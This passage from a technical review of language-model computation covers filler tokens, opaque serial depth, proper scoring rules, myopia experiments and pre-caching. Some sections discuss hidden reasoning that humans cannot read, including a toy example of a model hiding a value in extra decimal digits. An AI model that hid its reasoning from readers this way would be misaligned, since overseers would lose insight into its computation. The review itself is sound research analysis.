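Recent large models can use filler without such preparation. Greenblatt found that a count from 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues tested open-weight models on four kinds of problem while preventing them from reasoning in words. The models had to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died, add the atomic numbers of two chemical elements, give the last letter of a name they first had to look up, and solve a short system of equations.

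| Problem | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | | |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% | 39% → 48% |
| Last letter of a looked-up name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Each entry gives accuracy without filler and then with it. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and the benefit levelled off or reversed when the filler was very long. Kimi K2.5 could also produce the filler itself. In the attempts where it wrote out a count to 25, its accuracy on the equations was 45.8%, up from 28.7% without filler.

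Filler is unlikely to help only by signaling to the model that it should try harder. Filler placed before the question would be just as good a signal, but it didn't help. The filler columns also contained results that the model used. When Brauer and colleagues copied the columns' stored contents from one question into another that used the same number but a different fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the second question's possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

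On systems of equations where each equation depends on the one before, filler dots seem to have helped the network do its ordinary single-pass computation more reliably, rather than adding depth. Brauer and colleagues converted the numbers at each layer and position into the token they most resembled. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer's own position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order from lower layers to higher ones, but spread over many positions. When the model wrote its reasoning in words, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Extra positions may let the network finish each step in fewer layers, which leaves room for more steps within the same depth limit.

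The errors fit this account. When a model got the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, Brauer and colleagues could usually find both numbers in the filler columns but not their sum. The model had retrieved the two numbers, which can be done in parallel, but had failed to add them, which can only be done after both are retrieved.

Filler also helps little when a model can't do the task at all. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a model given no example problems scored 0% with and without filler. When the prompt included examples, some kinds of filler seriously disrupted the model's output. If a quarter or more of the tokens were animal names, the model stopped giving short answers like those in the examples and produced extremely long outputs.

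Another way to add width is to sample many short chains of thought and take the most common answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compare this with a single long chain on a task that gives a network of points and asks which of two targets is connected to a starting point. They prove that one chain of polynomial length can always solve it. If TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, as theorists generally assume, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than chance on large networks.

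A simplified model helps explain why. Suppose that each written step can look up the neighbours of one point in a network made of two separate paths of 100 links. A chain of 99 lookups always finds the answer. A chain of 49 or fewer has exactly a 50% chance of being right, and voting among many such chains doesn't improve on that, because none of them can read what the others have found. In tests with a small transformer trained on such tasks and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Mirtaheri and colleagues found a range in which slightly shorter chains needed many more samples to reach the same accuracy.

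### How much depth stays hidden

How much of a long computation a person could read is important for AI safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce opaque serial depth to measure the part a person couldn't read. It is the longest sequence of operations between two points that people can interpret, such as two written tokens. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

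The upper bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithm comes from attention, which adds up contributions from every position. Adding 100 dots to a text of 100 tokens adds 20 operations to more than 11,000, so filler gives the model practically no extra depth. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning instead, the whole computation can be up to about 500 times as deep as a single pass, though its opaque depth stays almost the same.

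Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates these bounds automatically, though its results for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than their own calculations. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion parameters active at a time. In this design, each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks in a layer. The program gave a bound of 4,096 operations for this model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They infer that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less depth, but the two models also differ in their number of layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

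Other architectures allow much more hidden depth. In a recurrent network, each position passes its internal state to the next within the same layer, so the longest hidden path grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With latent reasoning, which feeds back numbers instead of words, the path grows with the number of layers times the number of hidden steps. For 60 layers and 500 steps, this is again about 30,000 layers, but with no readable text in between. If a model can store unreadable numbers in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, the hidden depth has no limit.

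These figures depend on a judgement about what people can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count written tokens as interpretable, partly because models learn them by imitating human text, but they acknowledge that training for correct answers weakens this reason. In the filler experiments, a dot counts as readable but reveals nothing about the atomic numbers in the column above it. Low opaque depth limits how long a hidden chain of steps can be, but a model can still do a lot of hidden work in parallel.

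Hidden depth is also more efficient for some problems. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies questions made up of smaller questions in a tree, such as (6 + 2) × (4 − 5). This one has three operations on two levels, since the addition and subtraction can happen together. A balanced expression with 1,024 numbers has 1,023 operations on only ten levels. The paper shows that a transformer needs roughly one layer per level, while its method with written tokens uses a number of tokens proportional to the size of the tree. A logarithmic number of tokens is not enough, under the usual assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. However, writing tokens lets one small model answer questions of any size.

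A looped transformer gets this depth by reusing its layers. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) prove that the number of loops it needs grows with the depth of a computation, while the number of written tokens grows with the total number of operations. The large expression would take about ten loops or about a thousand written tokens. However, the looped model must be wide enough to hold all the results on a level at once, and each loop recomputes every position in the text. Xu and Sato still think a loop and a token take a similar amount of time, because modern hardware is good at parallel work.

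Written tokens have an advantage when the task involves chance, because the model can build its next step on a randomly sampled token. Xu and Sato show that this lets the model estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a network so that no two neighbours match. It also lets the model sample from some distributions that a looped or latent model without random choices can't reproduce.

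## Does next-token loss reward a token for making later tokens easier to predict?

When the training text is fixed, next-token loss does not reward a token for making later tokens easier to predict. Expected loss at each position is lowest when the model gives every possible token the probability with which it really occurs in that context, and the probability the model gives to one token does not change the loss at later positions.

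### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what actually happened. If the forecast is p and the outcomes really occur with frequencies r, the expected score is

Σᵢ rᵢ · score(p, i)

where score(p, i) is the grade for forecast p when outcome i occurs. As Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, define it, a rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than r itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one.

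Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a weather forecaster is scored by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and the true chance of rain is 70%. An honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70, so she scores higher by exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of that probability, removes this incentive. Under it, the honest forecast averages −0.61 and a forecast of 90% averages −0.76. A forecast of 100% averages minus infinity because it gives dry weather a probability of zero.

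Cross-entropy loss is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. Its expected value splits into two parts:

−Σᵢ rᵢ ln pᵢ = H(r) + KL(r ‖ p)

H(r) is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how uncertain the next token is, and the model can't change it. KL(r ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's forecast matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. The model can therefore lower its expected loss only by moving its forecast closer to the true distribution.

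Shao and colleagues show that the same reasoning covers whole texts. The total expected loss is a sum with one term per position. Each term averages over true preceding text and doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities for that text, so the sum is lowest when every conditional probability is right. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule applied one token at a time, including two alternatives to cross-entropy that Shao and colleagues used to train translation and summarisation models.

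Cross-entropy training makes a model better at predicting the later tokens in a text, but it does not favour early tokens that would lead to more predictable later ones, because the text already fixes both. Descriptions of the loss sometimes blur this distinction, as when *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) refers to a "pressure towards subsequent predictability" in cross-entropy training.

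### A helpful step that stays rare

A small example shows how much accuracy this can cost. Suppose every training text contains a question and its correct answer, and in 10% of the texts a helpful step S comes before the answer. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 after S and 0.5 without it. Let q be the probability that the model gives to S at the point where S may appear. The expected loss, in natural logarithms (nats), is

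−0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q) + (−0.1 ln 0.99 − 0.9 ln 0.5)

The bracketed term is the loss on the answers, about 0.625. It doesn't depend on q, because S appears in 10% of the texts whatever the model predicts. But during generation the model writes S itself with probability q, so its accuracy is 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q).

| Probability given to S (q) | Expected training loss | Accuracy on the model's own samples |
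|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 54.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 4.77 | 98.5% |

Training moves the model toward the top row, which has the lowest loss and the worst accuracy. If a model started with q = 0.99, further training on these texts would push q down to 0.1, and the model would lose a habit that nearly always led to the right answer.

The loss does reward better answers when S is missing. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.99 in those texts would cut the loss by about 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model to answer without S, even if the problem needs more serial depth than one forward pass has. In that case, its answers without S improve little, and it still writes S only as often as the texts contain it.

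### Oesterheld's toy model

Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, used a toy model to work out which parts of a network come under pressure to be myopic. The network receives an input x and has to predict two outputs in order:

y = f(x)
z₁ = g₁(y)
z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The shared encoder f processes the input once, which takes less computation than processing it separately for each prediction. The loss on z₁ updates the weights of f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ updates the weights of f and g₂. As in teacher forcing, g₂ receives the true z₁ during training, regardless of what g₁ predicted.

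The predictor g₁ is under pressure to be consequence-blind. It gains nothing by favouring a z₁ that makes z₂ easier to predict, as in the earlier example of paired symbols from the same comment. It is also under pressure to be prediction-myopic. Oesterheld illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, and suppose g₁ is large enough to compute them but g₂ isn't. For x = 10, the correct outputs are 55 and 89. In principle, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, hiding the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the last decimals. Then g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34.

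Training won't produce this trick, because g₂ is given the true value, 55, and never sees the extra digits. These digits would also make g₁'s answer slightly wrong, so training would remove them. But training will still teach g₁ to work out z₂ if doing so helps it predict z₁.

Both losses, however, adjust the encoder f. If f has limited capacity, it may trade some accuracy on z₁ for accuracy on z₂, so it isn't prediction-myopic. The same trade-off arises in the earlier hidden states of a transformer. But training doesn't reward f for influencing which z₁ the network outputs in order to improve z₂, because g₂ never receives that output during training.

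This last conclusion depends on teacher forcing. If g₂ received g₁'s prediction instead of the true z₁, the loss on z₂ would still not adjust g₁'s weights, so training would still push g₁ to drop the hidden digits. But the loss on z₂ would adjust f, and training could reduce that loss by changing y so that g₁ produced an output g₂ could use. Developers could prevent this with a stop-gradient, which blocks corrections from passing back through g₁'s output.

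A transformer uses the same weights to predict the token at every position, so it lacks the protection that separate weights give g₁ in the toy model and depends instead on being fed the true text. In the example with step S, if training still scored the first token against the text but scored the answer after the model's own first token, total loss would be lowest at a q of about 0.22. The model would then write S about twice as often as the texts do, though still far less often than would be best for the answer.

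The post itself, by the pseudonymous writer janus, also concludes, in general terms, that "LLMs are not incentivized to predict tokens that make the future easier to predict." Janus adds that a prediction should not depend on whether the token would help the model control what comes next during generation.

### Why an imperfect predictor may avoid confusing tokens

A model with inexact probabilities can sometimes lower its loss by considering how predictable the text after each candidate word would be. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed a correction that adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. They set the strength of this adjustment with a single number, chosen to minimise the ordinary next-token loss on real text.

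Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, extend the idea from the next word to the whole remaining text. They prove that this correction can bring the uncertainty of a model's generated text into line with its loss on human text, without raising that loss. The proof assumes another model can learn to predict the future uncertainty accurately. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

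This is consistent with the argument from proper scoring, because the correction works by fixing errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose that a garbled word follows a certain phrase 1% of the time, the model gives it 2%, and garbled words always leave the model very uncertain about what comes next. A rule that lowers the probability of tokens that lead to uncertainty could lower the 2% to 1%, which would cut the expected loss on this choice from 0.059 to 0.056. If the rule lowered the probability to 0.1%, the model would almost never write the confusing word, but the loss would rise to 0.070. If the original probabilities were exact, the best strength for the correction would be zero.

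A network could learn through ordinary training to treat difficulty in predicting later tokens as a sign that a token is unlikely. It would then avoid some tokens that make later ones hard to predict, as a model that steers toward predictable text would, but only until its probabilities matched the text it was trained on.

### Steering without an incentive

A model may behave non-myopically even if the loss doesn't reward it for doing so. Oesterheld cautioned that inductive bias might favour a very non-myopic model that understands its own situation. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A network might also acquire an internal goal, such as low prediction error over a whole text, that leads to the right probabilities during training but not afterwards. Real training also always stops before every probability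 is right.

On text like the training text, proper scoring limits how far a model can favour tokens that make later tokens easier to predict. In the example with step S, raising q from 0.1 to 0.11 adds only 0.0005 nats to the loss, so unfinished training could easily leave an error of that size. But the loss doesn't push such errors towards tokens that make later ones easier to predict. Raising q to 0.2 adds 0.037 nats, and raising it to 0.99 adds 3.8, an error that training would very likely correct if the situation were at all common.

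A large bias could survive more easily where the loss never measures it. A model that gave S a probability of 10% when reading human text and 99% when continuing its own text would have the same training loss as an unbiased predictor, because training contains only human text. Such a model would have to distinguish its own writing from everyone else's. Janus reported that larger models often make this distinction, because generated text drifts from what is typical of the training data. One commenter was sceptical and asked for examples, and another said they had seen the same thing in a model whose outputs they weren't allowed to share.

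### The 2022 steering test

Murphy and Megan reported an experiment on non-myopia in a 2022 forum post, *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*. They call a language model non-myopic if it can incur a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several tokens. They knew of no earlier public experiment that tested specifically for myopia in machine learning models.

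Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between two answers. In a typical case, answer A was an obscene rant about the moon landing and a flat earth, and answer B was "Hi, I am here to help". They compared only the next-token probabilities of "A" and "B". They reasoned that, because the letters themselves are harmless, a model would avoid "A" only if it anticipated the words that would follow.

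Murphy and Megan tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the four corresponding InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Averaged over 1,088 prompts, the original models showed almost no preference. All the InstructGPT models except Curie clearly preferred the harmless option. On 1,122 control prompts, where both options were toxic or both were harmless, all the InstructGPT models came close to an even split. Murphy and Megan warned that the prompts combined only about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so the true margin of error was probably larger than they calculated.

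They later concluded that the result didn't establish non-myopia. A model that accounts only for the next token might still avoid "A" because the letter stands next to toxic words in the prompt. To separate the two explanations, they planned a second experiment with two kinds of prompt. In the first, the letter alone would be a complete answer. The second described a coin toss and implied that the model would have to repeat the chosen statement in full. If a model avoided the toxic option more strongly with the second kind of prompt, they would count that as non-myopia.

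Commenters questioned whether this would settle anything. One pointed out that if a prompt introduces an AI that never says anything offensive, any good next-token predictor will avoid "A", because an offensive reply is unlikely to follow. The definition appears to classify this predictor as myopic, although it behaves just like a model that steers. The reply was that both kinds of model would indeed steer away in this case, and that the evidence had to come from prompts without such an instruction.

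Another commenter used "myopic" for a model that ignores later tokens, and argued that GPT-3 clearly wasn't myopic because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Someone replied that working out the later word still helps the model predict "a" or "an", and is therefore myopic in the sense that matters for safety. In this report's terms, the commenter was denying cognitive myopia, while the person who replied was defending something closer to consequence-blindness.

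A deeper problem with the definition is that a preference for "B" over "A" doesn't measure whether a model trades higher loss at one position for lower loss at later ones. A model with exact probabilities can't gain from this trade, because its expected loss is already as low as possible at every position. A network with limited capacity can make the trade in its hidden computation, as Oesterheld's encoder does.

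The experiment is also weak evidence about next-token training on human text, because only the further-trained models steered, and they steered away from toxic text rather than towards predictable text. Their further training was also less clearly non-myopic than Murphy and Megan had first assumed. OpenAI had trained most of these models by ordinary imitation of human-written demonstrations and of model outputs that human raters had given full marks, rather than by the reinforcement learning on human feedback that Murphy and Megan had expected to produce the effect.

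### How predictable is a model's own text?

If next-token training produced a strong preference for later text that is easy to predict, a model sampled at its own probabilities should drift into text that is easier for it to predict than human text. Researchers who study entropy for other reasons have measured something close to this, and they mostly find that the model's text drifts toward being harder to predict.

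Braverman and colleagues measured models' uncertainty on real text and on text the models had generated, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, perplexity rose from 23.7 on real text to 61.2 on its own text. It also rose for the three other models they tested.

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison on models of up to 72 billion parameters, most of them trained only on next-token prediction. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy was well above their loss on human text, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. Larger models had almost the same problem with articles and stories but did moderately better with code. Cao and colleagues favour the explanation that a model sometimes samples a rare token it has hardly seen in training,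 which disrupts its later predictions.

These results are evidence against a strong preference for predictable text, but they don't rule out a weak one. If errors raise entropy a lot and steering lowers it a little, entropy still rises overall.

Sampling temperature also affects whether generated text becomes more predictable. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, generated text with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Entropy stayed roughly flat over the text when they sampled each token in proportion to its probability, but fell when they lowered the temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. Even the base model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens, so text sampled at a lower temperature can become steadily more predictable without the model having steered towards predictable text.

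G. and Lindsey also tested whether models respond differently to their own text, which a model would have to do if it had a bias that appears only in generation. Models trained as assistants had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference, but the text treated as its own came from the assistant version. For a cleaner comparison, they used OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, and tested each version on text it had generated itself. The base version again showed essentially no difference.

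In OLMo 3 the difference first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good assistant replies, and only when the text was laid out as the assistant's turn in a conversation. Training the model to favour one reply over another in many pairs then extended the difference to other layouts, and reinforcement learning for correct answers increased it further. Supervised fine-tuning still uses next-token loss on existing text, so a model can come to treat its own text differently without any reward for the consequences of its tokens. G. and Lindsey suggest that the cause may be the selection of the replies, or that only the assistant's side is trained. Lower entropy on their own text means these later models have the ability that a hidden bias would need, but it doesn't show that they chose earlier tokens to make later ones easier to predict.

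Murphy and Megan sketched a more direct test for models trained only on next-token prediction. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data, and one of those times it is followed by a strange symbol and then a very long row of the letter "a". A consequence-blind model should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after "this". A model that steers towards easy predictions should give it a much higher probability, since nearly everything after the symbol would be trivial to predict. Murphy and Megan thought it might be too difficult to search real training data for such cases. Researchers could instead train a small model on artificial text with known frequencies, and add an equally rare symbol followed by random letters as a control. They would need to compare the probabilities of the two symbols in both the artificial text and text generated by the model, since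 a bias that appeared only during generation would not change the training loss.

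## Does training make hidden states serve later predictions?

Gradients from later losses pass back through attention to earlier positions, so next-token training rewards hidden states, though not tokens, for helping later predictions. The benefit has been slight in small models trained on ordinary text, but it seems to grow with model size.

### One gradient term for each pair of positions

To work out which loss trains which column, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine a transformer with a separate copy of its weights at each position. Let θᵢ be the copy at position i, and ℓⱼ the expected loss at position j. A real transformer uses the same weights everywhere, so its total gradient adds up the effects of all the copies:

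∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

There is one term for each pair of positions (i, j) where j is at least i. It measures how the weights used at position i affect the loss at position j. Earlier positions have no terms because the computation at position i can't influence them.

A text of three tokens has six terms. Three of them, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), train each column to make its own prediction. The other three, (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), train a column to produce hidden states that a later column can use. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms for columns' own predictions and 2,016 for later predictions.

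These counts are a poor guide to the strength of the two influences. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The part for each column's own prediction was consistently larger than the part for all later predictions combined.

As a commenter on the dialogue between habryka and dxu pointed out, a transformer can attend to a token 5,000 places back in the same way as one five places back, and the gradient flows back through the same connection. The lower layers can help with both the current prediction and later ones, but the top layer's output is used only for the prediction at its own position.

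### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can partly predict later tokens from the hidden states at an earlier position, but this doesn't show why the information is there. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help later predictions, even though they are useless for the present one. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the present prediction that happen to help later ones too. For example, a feature that identifies a text as French helps predict the next word and will still help a page later.

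Only pre-caching depends on the gradient terms with j greater than i, so Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching by removing those terms. In their myopic training, each column reads a detached copy of the earlier hidden states, which gradients can't pass through. A column still learns how to read the past, because its loss trains the weights that do the reading, but it doesn't learn to prepare anything for later columns.

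The exact definition of a myopic model takes some care, because a real transformer shares its weights across positions. Simply minimising each loss would let the shared weights improve the earlier columns as well, which is the very thing the definition has to exclude. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed. Weights θ̃ are myopic if no other weights θ, used only at the present position, would lower the total loss

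Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model without this restriction. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds myopic weights under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Real networks don't meet this condition, so the experiments only estimate the gap.

A small gap can also hide a lot of pre-caching. Suppose that preparing for later tokens makes the present predictions worse by 0.30 and the later ones better by 0.32. The gap is then only 0.02, although the model spends much of its capacity on the future. The local myopia bonus measures this sacrifice in a particular trained model with weights θ*. It is the largest reduction in loss that new weights could achieve at the present position, if all the past hidden states still came from θ*:

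max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

### A task that needs pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which a small network could hardly succeed without pre-caching. Each position n has a random number xₙ and a coin toss zₙ, which comes up 1 with probability p. If the toss is 0, the correct output is simply xₙ. If it is 1, the correct output is a sum of ten sines computed from the previous ten numbers:

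yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The sine of 10xₙ is never useful at position n itself. But a two-layer network can solve the task easily if each column computes its own sine in the first layer, because the second layer then only has to add ten sines. Otherwise, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

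The losses below are divided by p because only tosses that come up 1 are difficult. A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26. The last column, calculated from p, gives the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

| p | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Chance that a sine is never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
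| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

The ordinary models solved the task, and the myopic ones did little better than answering zero. Wu and colleagues also looked for the sines in the ordinary models' hidden states by fitting simple formulas called linear probes. After the first layer, a probe could recover the sine for a column's own number but not for earlier numbers. After the second layer, the earlier sines appeared too, all along a single direction that stored their sum. The probe couldn't have computed the sines itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

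At p = 0.01, the network computed every sine even though it would never need nine out of ten of them. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compared this to speculative execution, in which a processor calculates results before it knows whether the program will need them. The task also shows that pre-caching needn't make the current prediction worse, because copying xₙ to the output is so easy that the first layer has room to compute the sine as well.

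### How much ordinary text rewards it

Human text may not contain much that works like the sine task. To find out, Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages cut to 64 tokens each. They compared four ways of training it:

| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| New model that reads the ordinary model's past hidden states | 3.26 |
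| Bigram baseline, which reads only the current token | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model gives the true token about 13% more probability than the myopic model does (as a geometric mean). Access to earlier columns lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. About 94% of the benefit of context therefore remained without training any column to help later ones, so breadcrumbs can account for nearly all of that benefit in this small model.

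The local myopia bonus in the third row is 0.02. If the ordinary model had been giving up accuracy on its present predictions to prepare for later ones, a new model that could use that preparation without doing any of its own should have gained much more. The true bonus may be somewhat larger, because it is defined by the best possible replacement and a single training run produces only a good one.

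The losses at different positions also fit the theory. On a long sample from a collection of books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of the context, where it could use all of its capacity for the present token. It then fell behind as the ordinary model accumulated information it had prepared at earlier positions. Little of this information can accumulate in 64 tokens, so the experiments on texts of that length could miss preparation that helps over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

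### Larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the behaviour of small models on natural language, while pre-caching becomes "non-negligible" in larger ones.

This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result in one respect. Ten million short passages weren't enough to train the larger Pythia models from scratch, so Wu and colleagues started every run from weights that ordinary training had already produced. The myopic runs may have kept some of the pre-caching they began with, which would make the measured gap too small. Or the larger models may have had more to relearn in the same number of steps, which would exaggerate how much the gap grows with model size.

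Earlier informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, showed a similar pattern. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers put stop-gradients in the attention layers of the myopic models, trained all eight on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for the two designs. Myopia reduced performance very little in the smallest model and more as model size increased. The post gives no figures for these differences, and the researchers describe the experiments as preliminary and caution against treating them as strong evidence.

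If Conjecture trained its models from scratch, as the post's wording suggests, its results don't share the weakness of the Pythia runs, and the agreement between the two is some evidence for the trend. Both sets of experiments are old, and their largest models are tiny by current standards. Extending the trend to today's leading models would be a guess, though a reversal seems less likely than a continuation.

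Both groups were interested in myopic training partly as a safety measure. If each forward pass served only the next token, researchers might find it easier to understand what the network computes and why. But the performance loss from myopic training grows with scale, so it would be largest in the models developers most want to understand. Myopic training also wouldn't change consequence-blindness, because the terms it removes never rewarded a token for its effects.

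### Multiplication and padding

Preparing for later tokens is more useful in arithmetic than in ordinary prose. Wu and colleagues trained the same small GPT-2 architecture from scratch to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, written backwards and padded with zeros. For example, 73 becomes 3700 when reversed and padded to four digits.

When either number had three digits or fewer, models from both kinds of training multiplied almost perfectly. With a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, models with ordinary training got 99% of the answers exactly right and those with myopic training got 26%. Neither kind of model could multiply two eight-digit numbers.

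The padding zeros are easy to predict, so their columns have plenty of spare capacity. To test whether the models used it, Wu and colleagues trained them on numbers of up to five digits, padded to either five or ten places. The extra zeros improved the ordinary model and made the myopic one substantially worse. They infer that the ordinary model had learned to do part of the multiplication in the padding columns, even though this didn't help predict the next zero. Myopic training did not reward this, and the longer input probably made it harder for attention to pick out the relevant digits.

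This plausibly explains how models learn to use filler tokens, which add width but no depth. Losses on the answer can train the filler columns to compute something useful for it, even when the filler itself is trivial to predict. The large models that benefited from dots and counting also had other kinds of training, so the multiplication result can't establish that they learned the skill this way.

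### When the true text removes the need to prepare

The gradient from a later loss trains earlier columns only to supply what the later column lacks. Under teacher forcing, the later column already has the correct tokens before it, which can remove the need for earlier columns to prepare anything. One example is the star graph, a small path-finding puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal.

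Suppose the links are 1→4→7→9 and 1→3→8→2, the goal is 9, and the training text gives the answer as "1 4 7 9". To predict the 4, the model has to trace the path back from 9. But once the true 4 is in the text, the model can predict 7 just by looking up the link from 4, and then 9 by looking up the link from 7. The losses on 7 and 9 soon become small without any help from hidden states at earlier positions, so they provide almost no training in how to choose the first step.

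*Looking beyond the next token* reports that models with ordinary training predicted this first step no better than chance. On paths of five points, they found the right path 50% of the time with two paths to choose from, 20% with five and 5% with twenty. The paper's method, Trelawney, changes the training data but keeps the next-token loss. In some training texts, it inserts a copy of a later part of the path between special markers just before the first step, for example "1 [7] 4 7 9". The 7 is fairly easy to predict because it leads to the goal, and the model can then predict the 4 because it leads to 7.

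After this training, the models solved all of these shorter puzzles even when they wrote the path in the ordinary order, without any inserted points. The paper suggests pre-caching or breadcrumbs as possible explanations but doesn't test which is correct. On puzzles with two paths of ten points, models writing in the ordinary order still did no better than chance. A model trained with randomly chosen pieces of the path got 91% right when it first wrote such a piece itself.

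### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains each position on more of the future directly. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) list it first among five families of alternatives to next-token prediction, which they blame for poor long-term planning. In the original version, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, several output heads share the same final hidden state. With four heads, the loss at position i covers the next four tokens of the true text:

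−Σₖ₌₁⁴ ln pₖ(xᵢ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

With this training, even the top layer's output has to contain information about four predictions instead of the usual one. After training, developers can discard the extra heads and use the first as a normal next-token predictor. A commenter on the dialogue said that the extra task helps the model learn more, or learn faster, and that the remaining next-token predictor does better on other tests.

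Each head's prediction doesn't depend on the tokens chosen from the other heads, so the model can't simply output all four tokens at once. In the earlier made-up language, where every text is either "Bx" or an A followed by a digit, taking each head's most probable token produces the impossible "Ax". Sampling from each head separately produces an impossible text 48% of the time.

A common solution is to treat the extra predictions as a draft. The model proposes several tokens, checks them all in one forward pass, and keeps those that agree with its ordinary next-token prediction. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues add this ability to existing models through further training, with a small extra module that makes the drafted tokens fit together. They report generating code and mathematics nearly five times as fast, and general chat almost two and a half times as fast,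 without any loss in quality. These speedups suggest that an ordinary model's hidden states already contain much information about the next few tokens, although the further training may have added some of it. Predictable text would also allow large speedups without much planning.

Other successors aim to reduce the computation needed for training. DeepSeek's version adds modules that reuse the final hidden states to predict further tokens one at a time, and the finished model runs without them. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a coarser method, where the network averages the inputs for a group of tokens and predicts the next group as an unordered bag. If the next three words are "all", "the" and "fish", the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one third. The model processes three times as much text with the same computation, but this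 objective doesn't teach it which word comes first.

### Latent lookahead

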